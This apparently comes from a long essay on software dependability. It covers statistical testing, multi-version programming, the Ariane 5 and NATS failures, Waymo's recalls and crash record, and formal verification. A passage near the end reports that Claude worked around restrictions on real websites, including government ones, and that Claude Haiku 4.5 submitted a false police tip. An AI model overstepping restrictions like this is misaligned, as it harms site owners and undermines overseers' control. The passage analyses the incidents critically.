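Testing could support the failure rate eventually required of the shutdown software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. In the early 1990s its designers wanted software that would fail to shut down the reactor on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down, and the regulators accepted that figure. Later tests supported the one in 1,000 figure. Showing that rate with 99 percent confidence takes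 4,602 demands without a failure, and showing one in 10,000 takes about 46,000.

The regulators still had to decide how to use an opinion that was less than certain. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 percent sure that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000 (a probability of 0.0005) but will say nothing more precise. Their method assumes the worst that is consistent with this opinion. With 99 percent probability the system fails at exactly that rate, and with 1 percent probability it fails every time:

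0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

The conservative estimate is therefore about one failure in 95 demands, and nearly all of that rate comes from the 1 percent of doubt.

A short test helps a great deal, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case consistent with the evidence is a failure rate of about one in 1,750. Because the expert gave no opinion about rates below one in 2,000, further success cannot bring the figure below that level unless the expert also gives some probability, however small, that the program has no relevant faults. An expert might reasonably do that for a simple program that engineers have analysed completely, but hardly for a very large one.

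### When the test no longer matches the system

These methods assume that customers use the same system as the testers, in the same conditions. Daniels and Tudor argue that this is seldom true of software. If programmers change anything, they must restart the test or show why the earlier hours of testing still count.

The operator of a driverless fleet has to choose between fixing problems promptly and leaving the system unchanged long enough to complete a statistical test. The recalls that Rivers describes followed incidents in which Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The company took its cars off freeways until it could be confident about closed lanes. This was plainly better than leaving the cars alone for 18 months to finish a test, but the altered fleet is a somewhat different system from the one that had been tested. Engineers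 can argue that a small change leaves most of the evidence intact, but that argument relies on their understanding of the program, and the statistics cannot confirm it.

Unchanged software can still fail when conditions change. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for about 35,000 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. Running a thousand copies would not reveal the fault any sooner, because they would all reach that date at the same time. Testing one computer for a million hours is also different from testing a million computers for one hour each. The Patriot missile system's clock error grew with running time, so a million one-hour tests would have missed it.

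Rare situations may also be too varied for a test to cover. Suppose there are a million kinds, and each occurs once in 10 billion hours. Together they occur about once in 10,000 hours, so a million-hour test would include about 100 of them. If the software mishandles 1 percent of the kinds, it fails on average once in a million hours, and there is a 37 percent chance that no failure occurs during the test. If a failure occurs and programmers correct how the software handles only that kind of situation, they remove one ten-thousandth of the risk. A correction that also covers similar situations would remove more. The test still gives a fair estimate of the total failure rate if the mixture of situations stays the same, but moving the cars to another city would change the mixture.

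Daniels and Tudor object to the statistical approach more generally. They put more trust in the standards for aircraft software, which rely on good practice and set no numerical failure rate for programs, and they cite the good record of certified aircraft software, which covered nearly 30 years when they wrote. That record is impressive, and the increasingly frequent disasters that Butler and Finelli predicted in 1993 have not happened in aviation. But even if all of the roughly 27,000 jets now in service had flown ten hours a day for 30 years, they would have accumulated only about 3 billion hours. That is just enough to support a rate of one failure per billion hours for the industry's software as a whole, and it is weaker evidence about any particular new program.

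### Several versions of one program

Engineers make reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding spares. This works well for parts that wear out, because two pumps rarely break at the same time. A spare copy of a program is less useful because it has the same faults. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having separate teams write their own versions from one specification. A voting device then takes the majority answer.

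Butler and Finelli calculate how reliable a system with three versions would be if the versions failed independently. If each version fails on one input in a million, a given pair fails together on one input in a trillion, and there are three pairs. At one input a second, the system fails about once in 93 million hours, which is ultra-reliable. Without independence, the designers can conclude only that the probability of failure in any hour is between zero and about one in 100.

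Testers can't establish by experiment that versions fail independently when failure rates are this low. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two versions that fail independently will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the pair actually fails together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. A 100-year test would still have a 92 percent chance of producing no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly take this as support for independence.

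Experiments can, however, reveal dependence among less reliable programs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known such experiment in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence task from the same requirements. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 0.07 percent of them, and six versions never failed. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at that average rate would be expected to produce no more than about 170 such inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and later experiments supported their finding.

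Using several versions still improved reliability. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's 1997 analysis of the same data, which found that a majority vote among three versions was on average five to nine times as reliable as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, a vote would have been nearly 500 times as reliable. Hatton concluded that several versions were worth having when failure is costly. However, the result comes from one experiment with students. Every version also had the same requirements, so a vote would not have corrected a mistake in the requirements.

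### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Teams may share training and habits, and so make the same mistakes. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed that versions tend to fail together even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. This measures how difficult the input is. Averaged over all the inputs that the program will receive, the probability that one version fails is E[θ]. On any particular input, two separately written versions both fail with probability θ(x)², so the average probability of a joint failure is E[θ²]. By the definition of variance,

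E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value that independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are difficult and cause each version to fail with probability 0.1, while the rest never cause a failure. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If versions failed independently across all inputs, two of them would fail together on one input in a million. Here they do so with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. When one version fails, the input must be difficult, so the other version's chance of failing rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. Under these assumptions, a majority vote among three versions is only about 3.6 times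 as reliable as a single version.

Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the result to teams that deliberately use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two versions can fail together even less often than independence predicts. This is a good reason to vary the methods, but engineers can't quantify the benefit without measuring how often the versions fail together, which they can't do by testing.

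### Two systems with identical backups

Designers often use two copies of the same program, which is the extreme case of dependence. The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical units to measure its position and motion, one active and one on standby. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of an inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traces the fault to a calculation kept from Ariane 4. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit format that cannot hold values above 32,767.

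Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, a number calculated from that speed grew too large for the software to handle, and the standby unit of the guidance system shut down. The active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.07 seconds later. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

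The designers had assumed that a unit would fail only through a random hardware fault, in which case it makes sense to shut it down and switch to the other unit. The calculation had worked on Ariane 4, but those flights tested it only at the speeds Ariane 4 reached.

On 28 August 2023 a similar failure disrupted air traffic across the UK. The system that prepares flight plans for controllers received one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route included two points with the same code, DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in northern France. In a preliminary report that September, NATS, the company that runs the service, said the software had confused the two points while working out the British part of the route. It could not produce a sensible result, so it stopped to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup took over, processed the same plan and stopped as well, less than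 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

Controllers still had safe data, but staff had to enter plans by hand, which was much slower, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. NATS said the system had processed 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering this problem. By the test formula, that record gives 95 percent confidence that such failures occur less than once in 5 million plans. At the system's average workload, one in 5 million would be about one failure every 20 months. A backup written by another team might have handled the plan, but separate versions tend to fail together on difficult inputs such as two distant places with the same name.

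### A complex channel with a simple one

In a 2012 paper, Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a way round the problem that uses two channels, or separate control systems. A complex primary channel does most of the work. The second channel is "possibly perfect", because it is so simple that it may have no faults. Sizewell B has roughly this arrangement, with a primary system of about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system.

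Littlewood had set out an early form of the argument in 2000. Suppose that the primary fails on one demand in 10,000, and that there is a 99 percent chance that the secondary is perfect. If it is perfect, it acts correctly on every demand, and the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the primary does. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then

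1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Testers would need about 4.6 million demands without a failure to show directly, with 99 percent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than one in a million demands. By this argument, they need about 46,000 failure-free demands on the primary, plus good reasons to believe the secondary is perfect.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that they are independent. This assumption is more plausible than assuming that two versions fail independently. A difficult demand can make both versions fail at once, but it can't make the secondary more likely to contain a fault, because whether the secondary contains one doesn't change from one demand to the next.

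An assessor's doubts about the two channels may still be connected. If the engineers misunderstood what happens inside the reactor, the primary channel may fail more often than they think and the secondary may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby treated this connection as a separate source of uncertainty.

The 99 percent figure needs its own evidence. By the formula for past successes, a company would need to have built 98 perfect secondaries in a row to justify the figure from its record alone. In practice, the company would have to rely on a proof that the secondary meets its specification, and on the specification being right.

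The argument is also most useful when a simple action is always safe. A secondary channel that shuts down a reactor may need to check only a few measurements against fixed limits. In a driverless taxi, a simple channel could brake when something comes too close, but it could not drive the passengers home or judge whether stopping on a level crossing is worse than continuing. A channel that could do those things would be too complex for anyone to believe it was perfect.

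## Situations no specification lists, and how learned systems handle them

Suppose engineers removed every fault from a driverless car's software, so that it always did what its specification required. The car could still fail, because a specification covers only some of the situations on the road. Let D be the set of situations it covers, and for each situation s in D, let R(s) be the actions it permits. A program P is correct if

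P(s) ∈ R(s) for every s in D

This definition doesn't restrict what the program does outside D. The program will still do something there, but its action will be a side effect of code that programmers wrote for other purposes. Inside D, the permitted actions may be bad, and if R(s) is a mistake, a correct program will repeat it every time.

### Correct behaviour with the wrong instructions

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded, impassable stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the software could detect the water and slow the car, but the car might then drive in. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars (NHTSA, 2026). Slowing down and carrying on is a good response to a puddle, so the instructions may have been sound for most wet roads.

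Two sensible instructions can also conflict. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for such a bus and then drove off while the lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars were also instructed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited, its software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. The conflict had caused no trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Engineers found the cause in October, and the whole fleet had corrected software by 17 November. No collisions resulted, but police issued 12 citations.

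That correction may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 after Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses many times. Most of these incidents happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

### Limiting the conditions of use

Developers can keep a system out of many situations by restricting its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. The domain might exclude snow, or roads that the company has not mapped. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles has to approve the domain, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the department approved a larger one for the company on 21 November 2025.

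The domain gives protection only if the car can tell when it is about to leave it. A road may be dry when a trip begins and under water ten minutes later. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps only after a car got into trouble in the April flood. The domain's boundary is also a list of conditions, so it can't exclude a condition that nobody thought of.

The international standard for this problem is ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, published in 2022. It covers harm caused by an inadequate specification, or by sensors and algorithms that work as designed but are not good enough for the conditions. For example, low sun may dazzle a working camera, and the car may fail to detect a pedestrian. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers harm from electronics and software that malfunction.

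The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Analysts look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a highly reflective lorry, that could turn a weakness into a hazard. When they find one, the developers improve the design, restrict the domain, or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazards by driving long distances, running varied simulations and monitoring cars after release.

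This is a sensible procedure, and a company that follows it cannot dismiss an accident just because every part worked. But it can find only situations that the analysts imagine or that happen to occur during the search, and a simulator varies only the features somebody built into it.

Statistics can give some idea of how much remains undiscovered. A formula devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind nobody has recorded before:

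(number of kinds recorded exactly once) / (total events recorded)

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 300 of them were each the only one of its kind, about 3 percent of future unusual events will be of new kinds. The estimate assumes that the mixture of events stays the same and that somebody noticed each event and classified it correctly. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

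### The case for autonomics

Harel and colleagues argue that engineers cannot solve the problem by adding sensors, safety components and test cases to current practice. They propose an engineering foundation called autonomics, and concentrate on three gaps it would have to close in how engineers develop a system's decision-making.

One gap arises because even a single goal is hard to specify. An employer who replaces a cleaner with a robot could describe the actions (where and how to sweep), the things to remove (dust, hair) or the result (how the floor should look), but would still have to explain what to do about a plug that is in the way or an ornament that might break. Several goals together are harder to specify, because people often cannot say how a system should balance them even in one situation. Courts, for example, can spend a long time debating whether one person's decision was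 reasonable.

People also discover requirements by watching a system work. A golf cart that repeats its route with unusual precision may wear a track in the grass, and its owners may not think to forbid this until they see the track. Harel and colleagues propose shared vocabularies of objects and actions for each field, languages for setting priorities among goals, and tools that detect behaviour the specification doesn't mention.

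Another gap is in simulation and testing. Suppose testers place two posts slightly further apart than the width of a delivery vehicle, and the vehicle drives between them. It may have passed for the wrong reason, such as misclassifying one of the posts, so testers need to see its internal model of its surroundings as well as its movements. They also need simulators that can reveal side effects nobody asked about, such as splashing people or startling them by arriving silently.

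The remaining gap is in combining written rules with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers can write a precise rule about when to brake for a stationary obstacle and check the code against it. It is much less clear how to state what a component must do if it has learned to avoid collisions. A car might use learning to read speed signs and a written rule to stay below the limit. It might also follow written rules on a well-marked road and use learning on a road covered in sand, but then engineers must also choose a method for detecting the sand.

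Harel and colleagues claim that many of these difficulties would remain even if researchers solved all of machine learning's open problems, including accuracy, explanation, proofs of correctness and vulnerabilities, or if engineers used only traditional programming. The claim is convincing for goals, since somebody must still decide how long a robot should keep a customer waiting to protect a bystander. It is less convincing for perception and prediction. If "accuracy" includes accuracy in situations unlike the training examples, solving it would remove much of the difficulty of handling surprises.

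Harel and colleagues' paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. They also accept that no explicit specification can cover "the diversity and chaos of the real world", so better languages would help developers specify more of what they think of, but developers would still have to think of it themselves. They concede that insurance and the courts might allow people to deploy autonomous systems without any technical breakthrough.

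### What tests of behaviour leave out

Joseph Sifakis, one of the three, has since developed the criticism of testing in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). He points out that testers of ordinary software can measure what share of a program's statements or branches their tests have run, but have no comparable measure for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values set by training. They can record which parts of the network were active, but nobody knows how that activity relates to situations on the road. Tests for a car would have to combine many road layouts with many arrangements of traffic, speeds and weather, and testers have no good way to tell when they have tried enough.

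Sifakis cites simulations in which automated drivers coped with a difficult scenario but failed when researchers made it easier by removing some vehicles or relaxing the timing. Testers therefore can't rely on their usual shortcut of concentrating on hard cases, which works for a bridge because one that can carry 40 tonnes can also carry 20. Parnas had made a similar complaint about tests of ordinary programs.

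Behaviour also does not reveal why a system acted as it did. A car that runs a red light may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but give another goal priority. Sifakis writes knows(x, p) if system x has p stored in its knowledge, and may(x, a) if its rules permit action a. A knowing violation is then

does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

and an unknowing one is

does(x, a) ∧ ¬knows(x, ¬may(x, a))

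When a system breaks a rule, engineers need to add the rule if the system lacked it, or change the system's priorities if it had the rule and broke it anyway. To find out which fix is needed, they must be able to inspect the system's knowledge, but present networks don't generally store knowledge in a form that people can read. Sifakis would build autonomous systems around an explicit store of goals, rules and facts, and use machine learning mainly for perception and prediction. He describes using such a store to improve safety testing as a possible line of research, not a proven solution.

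A driving examiner cannot inspect a candidate's knowledge either. Sifakis answers that we assume a human candidate has a mental model of the world, some awareness of what other drivers intend, and the capacity for ethical judgement. But that assumption comes from long experience of people, and long experience of a machine might eventually justify a similar assumption about it. An explicit store of knowledge can also be incomplete, for the same reasons as a specification. Sifakis regards the hope that reasoning will emerge from larger models as a technically unfounded gamble, and we can test that claim by measuring how those models perform.

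### The case for learning

The opposing view is that developers do not need to list every situation, because a system can learn from examples and apply what it has learned to new cases. A programmer who writes rules for recognising cyclists has to think of cyclists with trailers, umbrellas and children on the back, whereas a network trained on very many pictures can often recognise a cyclist unlike any it was trained on. In one sense every street scene is new, since no two camera images are identical, so a car that could handle only the exact scenes in its training data could not drive at all.

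In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), machine learning pioneer Rich Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that used more computing power eventually did better. If driving follows the same pattern, an effort to write down everything a car should know may be wasted.

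Researchers measure how well a network generalises by testing it on examples that they kept out of training. The result applies to new cases only if they resemble the training examples in kind and proportion. Let p be the share of situations that are unfamiliar, e₁ the failure rate in familiar situations and e₂ the failure rate in unfamiliar ones. The overall failure rate is

e = (1 − p)e₁ + pe₂

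Suppose a car mishandles one familiar situation in a million and one unfamiliar situation in ten, and that one situation in 100,000 is unfamiliar. Its overall failure rate is then low, about two in a million, but half of the failures come from unfamiliar situations. In a city where unfamiliar situations are ten times as common, the same software would fail about 5.5 times as often.

A health official who wants fewer people to die on the roads should care mainly about e. Whether anyone can trust the system in unanticipated situations depends on e₂, which can be high even when e is low.

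### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis now provide good evidence about e. Waymo has published data on about 271 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

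Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury. The approximate totals below follow from the differences and percentages that the company gives.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise percentage. If Waymo's true rate were three times the observed rate, nine such crashes would be expected, and there would still be about a 2 percent chance of seeing three or fewer. Even at that rate, the reduction would be about 85 percent.

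An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, although the difference was smaller. Waymo had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo had the higher rate only in Austin, possibly by chance, since it had only recently begun driverless operation there.

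In a 2019 lecture described in SciLogs' *Can We Trust Autonomous Systems and Seeing the Classics*, Sifakis criticised manufacturers who treated a hundred million miles without an accident as proof of safety. Waymo has better evidence because it counts its cars' accidents and compares their rate with that of human drivers. It is now hard to argue that the cars are more dangerous than people in ordinary city driving.

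Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers is weaker evidence about other conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. In an earlier version of the comparison, Waymo described the human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, which exclude freeways. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A car that is always attentive would have fewer crashes than that average even if it handled surprises worse than a sober, alert person.

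### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. According to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, this happened because the cars could not operate without working signals.

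Waymo gave a different explanation a few days later. Its cars had instructions to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout produced so many requests at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

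If that account is right, each car had a workable instruction for a dark signal, but nobody had planned for thousands of dark signals in one afternoon. The result resembles an overloaded cloud service, where a procedure meant for occasional problems fails when everyone needs it at once. Human drivers were also slow and confused that day, but they did not all depend on one support team. Sifakis describes another case, in which a group of driverless cars blocked a junction for hours because no car could resolve the jam on its own.

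The crash comparison does not measure this kind of failure, because a stationary car rarely injures anyone directly. It can still delay an ambulance, and a blackout affects the whole fleet at once.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo had more persistent trouble with freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases of its cars entering them in spring 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its operational response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In some cases the software may not have recognised the construction zone. It could also prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone, a conflict between goals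 like the one at the school bus.

Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days. Waymo's cars share their software, so several of them can reach the same roadworks and misread the cones in the same way. When a human driver misreads them, the next driver may well read them correctly. A calculation that treats every mile as independent evidence will underestimate the risk of these common-cause failures.

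Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow cars down when they might be in one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that at least eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo issued another update on 6 November, and a few days later three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. However, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incident with three cars on Route 101 to 5 November. If this was the same incident, it happened before the update, so it is not evidence that the update failed.

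California's regulator restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the regulator found that the company's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped using freeways in every city. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed its recall on 19 November. Claims Journal reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. The cars' obstacle avoidance may have kept people safe after the software had misjudged where to drive, but road workers rely on traffic staying out of those lanes altogether.

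A second recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was there. Missy Cummings had suggested a similar lapse of memory in the case of the cat Kit Kat, but the reports do not establish that one caused this collision. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

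Of the cases in this record, the rolling road block comes closest to testing general understanding. A police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, and one Waymo tried to drive past. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls first meeting such a road block after moving to California. Hogan was confused, but slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer who swerves in front of traffic with flashing lights probably does not want to be passed. This is one driver's anecdote, and some people would no doubt try to pass, but it illustrates how people can handle a situation without a specific rule for it.

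These situations were all foreseeable. In 2019 Harel and colleagues listed police signals, poorly marked temporary diversions and flooding among the things that would be hard for autonomous vehicles. Within seven years Waymo had issued recalls over closely related problems. Most of these cases were therefore not unanticipated in the strict sense. The developers knew the general kind of situation and gave the cars some instructions for it, but the cars failed on particular variants or when instructions conflicted.

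Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems one at a time, as they come up. This is Hoare's account of improvement through use, and it may prove right. But the problems with closed lanes and school buses both continued after a repair, which is reason for caution. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so the number of entries into closed lanes could rise even if a repair made them less frequent per mile. Without the number of freeway miles, it is impossible to tell whether they became more or less frequent.

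### AI models on unfamiliar tasks

The case for learning is stronger for general AI models, which can write, program and use a computer, than for cars, because the models' developers can't list what users will ask for. ARC-AGI-3 tests how such models handle unfamiliar tasks, using small, game-like environments that come without instructions. The player has to try things out, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and on how few actions it needs compared with people.

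When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the environments, but the best models scored below 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a score of 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

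The models worked out what to do in each game even though nobody gave them a specification of it. These results are strong evidence against the claim that learned systems can deal only with situations like those in their training data. They also weaken Sifakis's dismissal of larger models, although developers improved more than model size in those eight months.

The same results are also a reason for caution about dependability, because Astra's success on new tasks depended considerably on the software around it. Astra scored 100 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than in the standard setup. An autonomous system would need the right surrounding software in place before an unfamiliar situation arose.

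Trial and error is also harmless in a game, where a wrong move only lowers the score. A player that gave up at every obstacle would do badly. On a road or a live website, however, an experiment can have permanent effects, and the right response to an obstacle may be to stop and ask. A model can get better at solving unfamiliar problems without getting better at recognising when not to attempt them.

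In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Working around obstacles often makes a model useful, for example when a program will not run and the user wants it repaired, but it does harm when somebody put the obstacle there on purpose.

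Sifakis's formulas help separate the possible explanations. If a model represented a restriction as a technical obstacle rather than a prohibition, clearer instructions might be enough. If it recognised the prohibition but gave the task priority, its developers would have to change its priorities. The model's actions on the website could look the same in both cases. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how often Claude met a restriction and stopped, as well as the number of such incidents.

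Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this narrowed the conditions of use after the system had already acted. In one incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The incident went unreported for about two months. The site marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did no damage, but according to Fortune (October 2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

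## Proving that programs meet their specifications

Testers can try only a sample of the situations in a specification. Formal verification covers all of them, much as a mathematician can prove something about every triangle without measuring any. A person or a program writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

### A proof about five lines of code

Suppose a delivery robot records how many millimetres it has moved in each tenth of a second. At its top speed of 36 kilometres an hour, the figure is 1,000. This program adds up n such readings to find how far the robot has travelled since it was switched on:

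```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + reading[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification consists of a precondition, which must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. The precondition is that n is not negative and every reading lies between 0 and 1,000. The postcondition is that the total equals the sum of the n readings.

The loop is the hard part, because it may run any number of times. To deal with it, the prover needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after every pass. A suitable one here is

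total = the sum of the first i readings, and i ≤ n

Before the first pass, i and the total are both 0, so the invariant is true. Each pass adds the next reading to the total and raises i by one, so if the invariant is true before a pass, it is also true afterwards. The loop stops when i equals n, and the invariant then implies the postcondition. This argument applies to lists of every length.

However, it assumes that the computer always adds correctly. Many programs store a whole number in 32 bits, which can hold nothing above 2,147,483,647. A total that passes this limit typically wraps round to a large negative number. If the total is a distance counted in millimetres, the limit is about 2,147 kilometres. A robot tested at full speed for eight hours would travel only 288 kilometres and show no fault. The failure would come after about 60 hours at full speed without a restart.

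A verification tool that models 32-bit arithmetic would reject the program, because it could not prove that the new total always fits. The programmer could store the total in 64 bits, or add to the precondition that n is at most 2,000,000. In the second case, the invariant must also state that the total is at most 1,000 × i, which keeps it within two billion. The robot then needs a restart at least every 55 hours. The precondition documents this limit, whereas the Patriot crew at Dhahran was never told how long their system could safely run between restarts.

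### The seL4 kernel

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose operating system kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it does only the most basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification states what each request does, an executable version adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code is what runs. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code can do only what the executable version allows, and that the executable version can do only what the abstract specification allows. They made no assumptions about how programs running on the kernel behave, so the result covers faulty and malicious ones. So no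 request, whatever its values, can trap the kernel in an endless loop or crash it, as some did to the operating systems in the Ballista tests.

The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on reusable tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Most of the proof effort went into proving more than 150 invariants, because every kernel operation had to preserve each one.

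Verification also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a version for another type of processor had exposed before verification began in earnest. The kernel could pass a message in 224 processor cycles, nearly as fast as a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly code, which took 206.

Klein and colleagues acknowledged that their proof assumed the compiler, the hardware and the assembly code were correct, and that it left out about 1,200 lines of code that start the system. They also conceded that the code might have "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains", but answered that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the code and much easier to think about.

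Some of those gaps have since closed. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, extended the proof to the compiled machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler in some configurations. According to the seL4 project, users and testers have found no departure from the specification in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code, and in unverified versions for several processor cores. The project is reporting on its own product, but the contrast is still persuasive because the verified and unverified code belong to the same kernel and run in the same systems.

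### A proved compiler and ten ordinary ones

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into incorrect machine code. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of the program. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared CompCert with ten compilers that had no such proof.

Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, each of which has only one correct result. The researchers translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the answers. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. All 11 compilers they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

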